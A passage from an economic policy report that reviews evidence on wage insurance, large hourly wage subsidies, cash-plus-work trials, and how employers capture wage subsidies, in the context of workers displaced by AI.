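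Gary Burtless reported in 1985 that the vouchers in Dayton harmed the job seekers who carried them, and he suspected that employers took a voucher as a warning sign about the applicant. Glasner and Ozimek's subsidy would avoid this stigma because it covers every worker on a given wage and requires no certificate. David Neumark and Diego Grijalva compared state hiring credits in 2017 and found no clear effect overall. Credits aimed at the unemployed did better, as did credits that states could take back if the jobs weren't created. Some credits mainly increased turnover, with firms hiring more people but employing few more at any one time.

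### Insuring the old wage

The United States offered wage insurance until 2022 as part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year could receive half the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000 in total. For example, a worker whose pay fell from $50,000 to $40,000 a year could receive $5,000 a year.

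If *w₀* is the old wage and *w* the new one, the worker's pay including the insurance is *w* + 0.5(*w₀* − *w*). Glasner and Ozimek's formula is the same, except that it replaces 0.5 with 0.8 and the worker's old wage with a national target wage. Hyman and colleagues explain that the insurance speeds up a return to work because workers accept lower offers than they would without it. They also search harder, since finding any job is worth more to them.

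They tested this by comparing workers who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with workers who were just under 50. Their data cover 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms. Disability benefit rules also loosen at 50, which would reduce work among the older group. To account for this, they subtracted the difference between the same two age groups among workers whose employers' petitions for trade assistance had failed.

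Eligibility raised employment by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years, but the effect faded to zero after four. Over those four years, eligible workers spent 1.26 fewer quarters out of work and earned $18,000 more, not counting the insurance payments. That is a gain of about a quarter over the $68,630 average for workers just too young to qualify. Hyman and colleagues found no sign of lower wages on re-employment, although critics of wage insurance fear that it pushes people into bad jobs. It also did not help people move into growing industries, which its supporters had hoped it would do.

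The scheme was cheap for the work it produced. Recipients collected an average of about $5,600. Even if every eligible worker had collected that much, the cost would have been $5,600 for 0.315 of a year of extra work, or about $17,800 per added job-year. Many eligible workers collected nothing, so the true figure is lower. The government also recovers some of the cost through taxes and saved benefits, and it breaks even if these amount to 31% of the extra $18,000 in earnings. Hyman and colleagues conclude that the insurance paid for itself.

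A larger scheme may achieve less. The estimated effect depends heavily on the adjustment for disability rules. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* reports that, among workers with failed petitions, those just over 50 had earned about $14,000 less after four years than those just under 50. The younger workers also had an unusual alternative. Trade assistance offered them long unemployment benefits if they trained, and training keeps people out of work for a while. In Hyman and colleagues' model, this does not seem to explain the result. But *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, found that insurance and training may have similar effects in the long run.

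The larger doubt is whether the results would hold at scale. Only about 30,000 people received the insurance between 2009 and 2021, and employers did not know who qualified, so they could not offer those people less. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) points out that trade assistance as a whole also missed many of the workers it was meant for. Schemes in Canada and Germany did worse. Canada's Earnings Supplement Project paid 75% of the gap between old and new earnings for two years, but only to people who found a full-time job within 26 weeks, and its effects were modest. That deadline would have excluded more than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work. In Germany, workers had to apply before they started the new job, and few did.

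Wage insurance suits people who fall from good pay to low pay. They may have a mortgage based on their old wage, and they tend to turn down jobs that pay far less, so a payment that makes up part of the difference can shorten their search. In *Wage insurance* (2016), Litan, an economist at Brookings, called it a way to help the middle class, and the amounts in the table support this. The table applies the American rules, apart from the age limit, to people who work 2,000 hours a year.

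| Hourly wage | Wage insurance over two years | 80% subsidy over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls from $30 to $20 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Falls from $24 to $20 | $8,000 | $0 |
| Falls from $24 to $12 | $10,000 | $12,800 |
| Falls from $12 to $10 | $4,000 | $19,200 |
| Always $12 | $0 | $12,800 |

Wage insurance can therefore treat two people in the same $12 job very differently because one used to earn more. A government can defend this as insurance, particularly if workers pay the premiums, but not as help for the poor. The 80% subsidy also continues after the insurance stops at the end of the second year. Wage insurance pays nothing to people whose wages fall while they stay in the same job, which is closer to what Azar and colleagues found in occupations exposed to AI.

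Supporters have tried for two decades to extend wage insurance beyond trade. In *Insuring America's Workers in a New Era of Offshoring*, Brainard, Warren and Litan (2005) proposed covering structural shifts of any kind, at a cost of roughly $25 per worker per year. In 2026 Litan estimated the cost of a version for AI in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* also calls for federal wage insurance.

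The trade scheme gives a rough idea of what the insurance would cost. McKinsey projects that 11 million workers may have to change occupation over a decade, or 1.1 million a year. If all of them collected the average $5,600, the insurance would cost about $6 billion a year. At the $10,000 maximum, it would cost $11 billion. Both figures are a small fraction of the cost of the 80% subsidy. Limiting the insurance to workers displaced by AI would be difficult, because AI will rarely be the only reason for a layoff. Officials who ruled on trade petitions already had to use considerable discretion to tell foreign competition from automation. Covering every displaced worker would be simpler but would cost more.

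### How far the results carry over to an 80% subsidy

No government has tested an hourly subsidy as large as the one Glasner and Ozimek propose. The EITC depends on having children, the Finnish and Swedish schemes depended on age, and Paycheck Plus paid a full-time worker earning $8 an hour a sixth as much as the proposal would. The Self-Sufficiency Project was as generous as the proposal, but it was for single parents on social assistance, who had to work 30 hours a week. It therefore provides little evidence about how a subsidy would affect a man in his forties who has stopped looking for work, or a cleaner who wants an extra shift.

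The gap matters because the cost per added job depends almost entirely on how people respond. If the 21 million workers paid less than $16 an hour earn $13 on average, the subsidy adds $2.40, or 18%, to their hourly pay. The table assumes that the scheme costs $100 billion a year and that people without jobs would otherwise have no income.

| Participation elasticity | Added workers | Cost per added worker |
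|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 190,000 | $516,000 |
| 0.25 | 970,000 | $103,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 million | $52,000 |

Kleven's findings fit the top row or an even smaller effect, and Chetty and colleagues' review fits the middle row. If the top row is right, the subsidy would be a very expensive way to create jobs and should be judged as a way to raise low pay. The figures would also change if people lost benefits when they started work. Losing benefits reduces the gain from working before the subsidy is added, so the same $2.40 an hour would be a larger proportional increase.

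These studies also do not show what happens to wages across a whole labour market. Most compare one small group with another in the same economy, where both face much the same prices, employers and machines. A subsidy for 21 million people, however, would change the number of applicants for nearly every low-paid job.

### Trials with both payments

No trial appears to have combined a universal cash payment with a wage subsidy, though a few have come close. The closest is the Minnesota Family Investment Program, a randomised trial of welfare reform that began in 1994. Families without earnings kept a basic grant. When a parent took a job, the programme raised the maximum grant by 20% and ignored 38% of earnings when calculating the payment. A parent with a basic grant of $10,000 a year who earned $8,000 would receive a payment of $7,040, for a total income of $15,040. Under the old rules,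 which eventually withdrew nearly a dollar for each dollar earned, the same parent would have had little more than $10,000.

Among single parents in cities who had been on welfare for a long time, the full programme, which combined financial incentives with compulsory job-search and training services, raised employment by 35% and earnings by 23%. In a group that got the incentives alone, more people worked than under the old system, but often part time, and their earnings barely changed. A guarantee can therefore be combined with a reward for work without reducing employment, at least where the system they replace heavily discouraged work. The parent in the example still loses 37% of the pay from the job, so the scheme is a negative income tax with a lower withdrawal rate and a work bonus rather than a true subsidy.

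Barcelona's B-MINCOME trial, from 2017 to 2019, topped up the incomes of about 1,000 poor households and placed some in programmes that included training and temporary jobs. The trial combined cash with an offer of work, as FitzRoy and Jin suggest, but the jobs went to only a small part of the sample. Later analysis found that adults who received the cash were less likely to be working than the comparison group.

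American cash trials have unintentionally combined cash payments with a wage subsidy, because low-paid parents in them could already claim the EITC. In the Texas and Illinois trial, income fell less among participants with children than among those without. The credit may have given parents a reason to keep working, or parents may have needed the money more. The trial cannot separate these explanations, because the comparison group could claim the same credit.

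In 2022, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues reported an experiment that compared paid work with cash alone among Rohingya refugees from Myanmar living in camps in Bangladesh. Employment improved mental wellbeing more than cash did, and two-thirds of those with jobs were willing to keep working for a while without pay. The result may not apply to warehouse workers in Ohio, for example, because people in a camp have few other ways to fill a day. But it suggests that a job can have benefits beyond its wage, and Korinek and Juelfs would subsidise work if people underestimate those benefits.

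A test of the combined scheme would need four groups: one receiving nothing, one cash, one a wage subsidy and one both. It would also have to be large, because it would need to measure how much the subsidy changes the effect of the cash. If 58% of participants normally had a job, detecting a change of four percentage points in the cash's effect on employment would take about 19,000 people, more than six times as many as OpenResearch enrolled. Giving half of them $6,000 a year for three years would cost about $172 million before any wage subsidy, a little over a third of what American cash pilots paid out between 2017 and 2025.

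## Evidence on how much of the money employers capture

A wage subsidy for 21 million people would bring more applicants to low-paying employers, some of which could then fill their jobs at lower wages. Workers would still receive the subsidy, but those employers would share the benefit. Supporters of a basic income expect it to raise wages, because people with another income can turn down the worst offers. If both effects are real, a basic income paid alongside the subsidy would offset some of the subsidy's downward pressure on wages.

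### How supply and demand divide a subsidy

The division depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity, *σ*, is the percentage rise in the work people offer when their pay rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, *ρ*, is the percentage change in the work employers want when the wage they pay rises by 1%, so it is negative. In a competitive market where every worker qualifies,

worker's share = −*ρ* / (*σ* − *ρ*)

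and employers get the rest. Rothstein (2009), in *Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?*, takes 0.75 and −0.3 as reasonable values for American women, which gives workers 0.3/1.05, or 29%.

Suppose the government pays $1 an hour to workers who earn $10 an hour. The wage that employers pay falls by 71 cents to $9.29, and workers take home $10.29. Their pay is 2.9% higher, so they offer 2.1% more work. Labour costs employers 7.1% less, so they want 2.1% more of it, which matches the extra work offered.

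Other elasticities give very different shares to workers:

| Supply elasticity | Demand −0.3 | Demand −1 | Demand −2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.75 | 29% | 57% | 77% |

Economists disagree about which column of the table applies. Rothstein notes that some studies of immigration imply a labor demand elasticity near −2.5, while studies of minimum wages suggest a value close to zero. Which row applies depends on how much the EITC draws people into work, which is also disputed. If it barely does, as Kleven argues, employers capture little in this model, because they gain only when more people compete for their jobs.

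### Estimates for the EITC

Rothstein used 1992 data on American women to compare the simulated effects of spending one more dollar on the EITC and one more dollar on a negative income tax for families with children.

| Gain or loss per extra dollar | EITC | Negative income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Women with children | +$0.83 | +$1.32 |
| Women without children | −$0.18 | +$0.23 |
| Employers | +$0.36 | −$0.55 |

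Employers get less than the 71 cents in the simple example because the EITC also leads some married mothers to work less, which raises pay in the jobs they compete for. Among single mothers, the main group the credit is meant to help, employers capture 55% of the extra money.

Women without children lose because they compete for the same jobs as mothers but did not qualify for the credit in 1992. If only half the workers in the $10 example get the $1 subsidy, everyone's hourly wage falls by about 36 cents, so workers who get the subsidy gain about 64 cents an hour and the rest lose about 36.

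The negative income tax raises wages because some parents work less and employers have to pay more to the people who remain. These results depend on elasticities that Rothstein chose, and they leave out the taxes that would fund each payment. Using data from 1995, Watson (2020) estimated that wages fall by 28 to 37 cents for each new dollar of EITC spending, which is close to Rothstein's figure.

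Leigh (2010), in *Who Benefits from the Earned Income Tax Credit?*, studied how wages changed when US states added their own supplements to the federal credit between 1989 and 2002. A 10% more generous credit was associated with a 5% fall in hourly pay for people who had not finished high school and a 2% fall for those with only a high school diploma. College graduates' pay did not change. Among the least educated, pay fell by about 6% for parents and 4% for people without children, even though few people without children could claim the credit. This fits the idea that the wage cut affects everyone who competes for the same jobs.

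Leigh's estimate of the fall in wages is hard to believe. A 10% supplement is worth $562 a year to a mother of two who earns $14,040, but a 5% pay cut would cost her $702. In the standard model, employers cannot capture more than the whole subsidy, and only a quarter of the least educated workers were eligible for it. Kasy reports that the economists Austin Nichols and Jesse Rothstein also found the estimate implausibly large and put employers' share at a little over a third. Leigh's second test, which compared groups by sex, age and education, found lower wages where more people qualified, but no clear sign of the increase in work that is supposed to lower them.

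### When employers can see the payment

Unlike American employers, who usually don't know which workers get the EITC, British employers knew who received the Working Families' Tax Credit, introduced in October 1999, because they paid it out with wages. In *Incidence, salience, and spillovers*, Azmat (2019) predicted what workers would have earned without the reform and compared eligible workers with similar people who did not qualify.

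The average eligible man earned £216 a week and could claim a credit of £45. Employers paid eligible men about 7% less than similar ineligible men, capturing 30% of the credit. Wages also fell across groups that contained many eligible men, which raised the employers' share to 38%. A more generous credit had no clear effect on men's wages, so Azmat attributes the cut to how the credit was paid. An employer who sees that a worker has become better off may guess that the worker won't leave over slightly lower pay.

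Extra competition for jobs is an unlikely explanation, because the credit hardly changed how much fathers worked. However, the result is not entirely certain, because the same test on 1996 data, before the reform, also shows a fall in eligible men's pay, though a smaller and only marginally significant one. This earlier fall shrinks and loses significance when Azmat adds data from 1997.

Between 2003 and 2010, Argentina gradually stopped paying family allowances through employers and sent them to workers' bank accounts instead. *Wage effects of employer-mediated transfers* (Garriga and Tortarolo, 2020) found that employers had kept part of the money by paying lower wages, especially in small firms and those with fewer union members.

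Both studies give reason to worry that employers would capture part of the subsidy proposed by Glasner and Ozimek, who want it to appear in every paycheck. Unlike the British credit, their subsidy would pay the same amount to everyone on the same qualifying wage, so a firm could not single out recipients among equally paid staff.

Subsidizing employers does not guarantee higher pay either. *Who benefits from tax incentives?* (2022) examined a tax credit for employers and found that low-skilled workers' earnings did not change, although nearly all of them met its conditions. The raises went to existing staff in high-skilled jobs, probably because they were the most expensive to replace. An employer subsidy may therefore protect a job from automation without raising its pay.

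### Whether cash helps workers hold out for more

Green examined the claim that a basic income strengthens workers' bargaining position, using a model in which workers and firms take time to find each other and then negotiate pay. In the model, the wage depends partly on what the worker would have without the job. A basic income raises that amount, but people also keep some of it while working, so they can accept a lower wage and still be better off working.

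Suppose a person gets $9,000 a year in welfare and loses all of it when they take a job. The government then replaces welfare with a $20,000 guarantee that shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar earned. Under the new system, taking a $16,000 job costs the person $8,000 in benefits instead of $9,000, so the employer has less to make up for and can offer a slightly lower wage. Taking a $24,000 job costs the person $12,000 instead of $9,000, so that employer has to offer more. Green concludes that replacing welfare with a basic income could lower the lowest wages and raise wages somewhat above them. For people who now get no support, the model predicts higher wages.

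In Green's equations, a payment that people keep in full whether or not they work cancels out of the wage bargain, so only the tax or withdrawal that comes with it affects the wage. The popular argument depends on an effect the model omits, which is that people with savings can wait for a better offer.

Evidence is mixed on whether workers get higher pay when they can hold out for a better job. Green cites research in which workers' pay rose when other industries nearby offered better jobs, but also an Austrian study in which changes in unemployment benefits had no effect on wages. A threat to leave for another firm may be more credible than a threat to live on benefits, particularly if the basic income is only at the poverty line. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients took longer to find jobs, but their hourly pay did not rise.

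That trial could not test whether wages rise when a whole town receives cash and fewer people apply for each job. The payments in Alaska and the Kenyan villages come closer to testing this, but local spending can also raise wages, so an increase would not prove that people had become choosier about jobs.

Green is also sceptical that a basic income would get rid of unpleasant jobs. If workers would accept $2 an hour less for a safer job, a firm already gains by making the job safer for $1 an hour, but not for $3. A basic income changes neither the cost of the improvement nor the wage cut workers would accept for it. Green allows an exception where firms have to pay for improvements before they hire anyone. Longer job searches could then lead firms to create more good jobs, though regulation would do this more directly.

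### Speenhamland

Critics of wage subsidies often cite an English precedent. Skidelsky's *Minimum Wage or Living Income?* describes how the authorities at Speenhamland in Berkshire began topping up low incomes in 1795, when bread was expensive. The amount depended on the price of bread and the number of children. Critics said farmers could pay less than a family needed to live on because taxpayers would cover the difference. In 1834 Parliament replaced the system with the New Poor Law, which confined relief to harsh workhouses.

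The scale guaranteed a man with a wife and two children seven shillings and sixpence a week when a large loaf cost a shilling. He had the same income whether a farmer paid him seven shillings or five, so he had no financial reason to resist a wage cut.

Later historians questioned whether this happened on the scale the critics claimed. In 1963 the economist Mark Blaug argued that the inquiry behind the 1834 law had confused cause and effect, and that parishes topped up wages because pay was already low and work was scarce. In 1990 the economic historian George Boyer gave employers a larger role, arguing that farmers who dominated parish government used poor relief to support labourers through the winter, so that other taxpayers bore part of the cost of keeping a workforce for the harvest. Speenhamland is therefore poor evidence that subsidies cause low wages, though it is a reasonable example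 of employers using public money when they help set the rules for spending it.

### Testing the 80% rule

The Economic Innovation Group replies that its subsidy fills only part of the gap between a worker's wage and the target wage, so if an employer cuts pay from $10 to $8 an hour, the worker's total pay falls from $14.80 to $14.40. The group argues that workers will notice and that rival firms will hire the best of them away. It accepts that a larger supply of workers will put some downward pressure on the wages employers pay.

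The problem is that a $1 wage cut costs the worker only 20 cents. The next table applies the 80% rule to a competitive market where everyone starts on $12 and no minimum wage prevents pay cuts.

| Supply and demand elasticities | Employer pays | Subsidy | Worker receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages do not respond | $12.00 | $3.20 | $15.20 |
| 0.25 and −1 | $11.34 | $3.73 | $15.07 |
| 0.25 and −0.3 | $10.07 | $4.74 | $14.81 |
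| 0.75 and −0.3 | $7.69 | $6.65 | $14.34 |

As the think tank says, the worker is well protected in every row, but the taxpayer pays more when wages fall. In the third row, the subsidy costs 48% more than it would if wages stayed at $12. A fixed payment of $3.20 would lower the wage employers pay only to $10.65. The 80% rule lowers it further because the government replaces most of each cut.

Competition may be weaker than this table assumes. Suppose each worker produces $15 an hour, and a firm loses about 4% of its staff for each 1% cut in take-home pay. Without a subsidy, the firm's most profitable wage is $12. Under the 80% rule, cutting the wage to $7.25 reduces take-home pay by only 6%, from $15.20 to $14.25. The firm loses 23% of its staff, but its profit on each remaining hour of work rises from $3 to $7.75.

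The Economic Innovation Group expects the subsidy to weaken such market power by bringing take-home pay at different employers closer together, so that they compete for the same people. This firm would keep paying $12 only if its workers became about six times as sensitive to pay. The narrower gaps may also reduce competition, since a rival has to spend another $5 an hour to raise a worker's take-home pay by $1.

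Firms rarely cut existing staff's pay so sharply, and workers would resent it. Employers could instead offer less to new recruits or leave wages unchanged while prices rise. Real wages would then fall gradually over several years, and a short trial could miss the decline.

### What a minimum wage changes

A minimum wage limits how far pay can fall. The table compares subsidies for the same firm, first with the $7.25 federal minimum and then with a $12 minimum.

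| Subsidy | Firm pays, $7.25 minimum | Worker receives, $7.25 minimum | Worker receives, $12 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12.00 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| 10% of the wage | $12.00 | $13.20 | $13.20 |
| 40% of the gap to $16 | $9.87 | $12.32 | $13.60 |
| 80% of the gap to $16 | $7.25 | $14.25 | $15.20 |

The third row shows the wage subsidy in the combined scheme. With the lower minimum, the government pays $2.45 an hour and the worker gains only 32 cents of it. With the higher minimum, the government pays $1.60 an hour and the worker gains all of it.

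The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The Earned Income Tax Credit* (2015) makes the general case for combining the EITC with a minimum wage, on the grounds that a minimum wage stops employers from capturing the credit. The evidence is mixed. Azmat suggests that the British minimum wage may explain why eligible women avoided the direct pay cut that men took, but Leigh found that minimum wages made little difference to who benefited from the EITC.

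A $12 minimum wage gives workers the whole subsidy but prevents the subsidy from increasing employment. In the competitive market with elasticities of 0.25 and −0.3, employers take on about 5% more labour because the wage falls from $12 to $10.07. The minimum could also lead to job losses if a machine can do the work for $11. Skidelsky opposes relying on higher minimum wages for this reason, and adds that they replace little of the lost support when a government cuts subsidies. When Britain planned such a swap in 2015, the Institute for Fiscal Studies estimated that the higher minimum would raise pay by £4 billion, against £12 billion in welfare cuts.

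In Slate, Yglesias accepts that a minimum wage and a wage subsidy work well together under current policy. He would abolish the minimum only once a basic income could serve the same purpose more flexibly. His plan sets the subsidy as a percentage of pay, which gives the firm in the table no reason to cut wages. Abolishing the minimum would be much riskier with a subsidy that fills part of a gap.

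### Whether a basic income cancels the fall in wages

Rothstein's results allow a rough test of the combined scheme, because the effects in the simulation grow in proportion to spending. If 60 cents of each dollar went to the EITC and 40 cents to the negative income tax, the EITC would lower women's wages by about 22 cents and the negative income tax would raise them by about 22 cents. Total wages would stay the same, though some groups could still gain and others lose. Rothstein's main simulation assumes that extra income alone does not make people work less, so wages rise under the negative income tax because the payment is withdrawn as people earn more, not because they are freer to refuse a job.

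A second estimate comes from the OpenResearch trial, in which an extra $11,400 a year reduced employment by 4.1 points, or about 7% of those who had jobs at the start. If the effect is proportional to the payment, a $6,000 basic income would reduce the number of people willing to work by 3% to 4%. The 40% subsidy would raise pay by 13% for someone on $12 an hour, which would attract about 3% more workers at a participation elasticity of 0.25. The two effects nearly cancel out, before counting the tax that funds the scheme. At an elasticity of 0.5, the subsidy's effect would be almost twice as large and wages would fall.

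Both calculations combine separate findings with theory. Several studies find that subsidies lower wages, and one large trial finds that cash makes some people work less, but neither shows that cash raises the pay of those who stay in work. The closest supporting evidence is about jobs rather than wages. Austria extended unemployment benefits for some workers in certain regions, and Kasy cites evidence from this policy that job seekers had been crowding one another out. No study cited here provides direct evidence of a basic income offsetting a wage subsidy's effect on pay.

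The offset also happens only if the people who leave work were competing for the subsidised jobs. If a basic income leads office workers to work fewer hours, cleaners gain nothing from that reduction in hours. Where the price of a robot already sets the wage, as in the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, neither a basic income nor a subsidy paid to workers changes what employers pay, so there is no fall in wages to offset.
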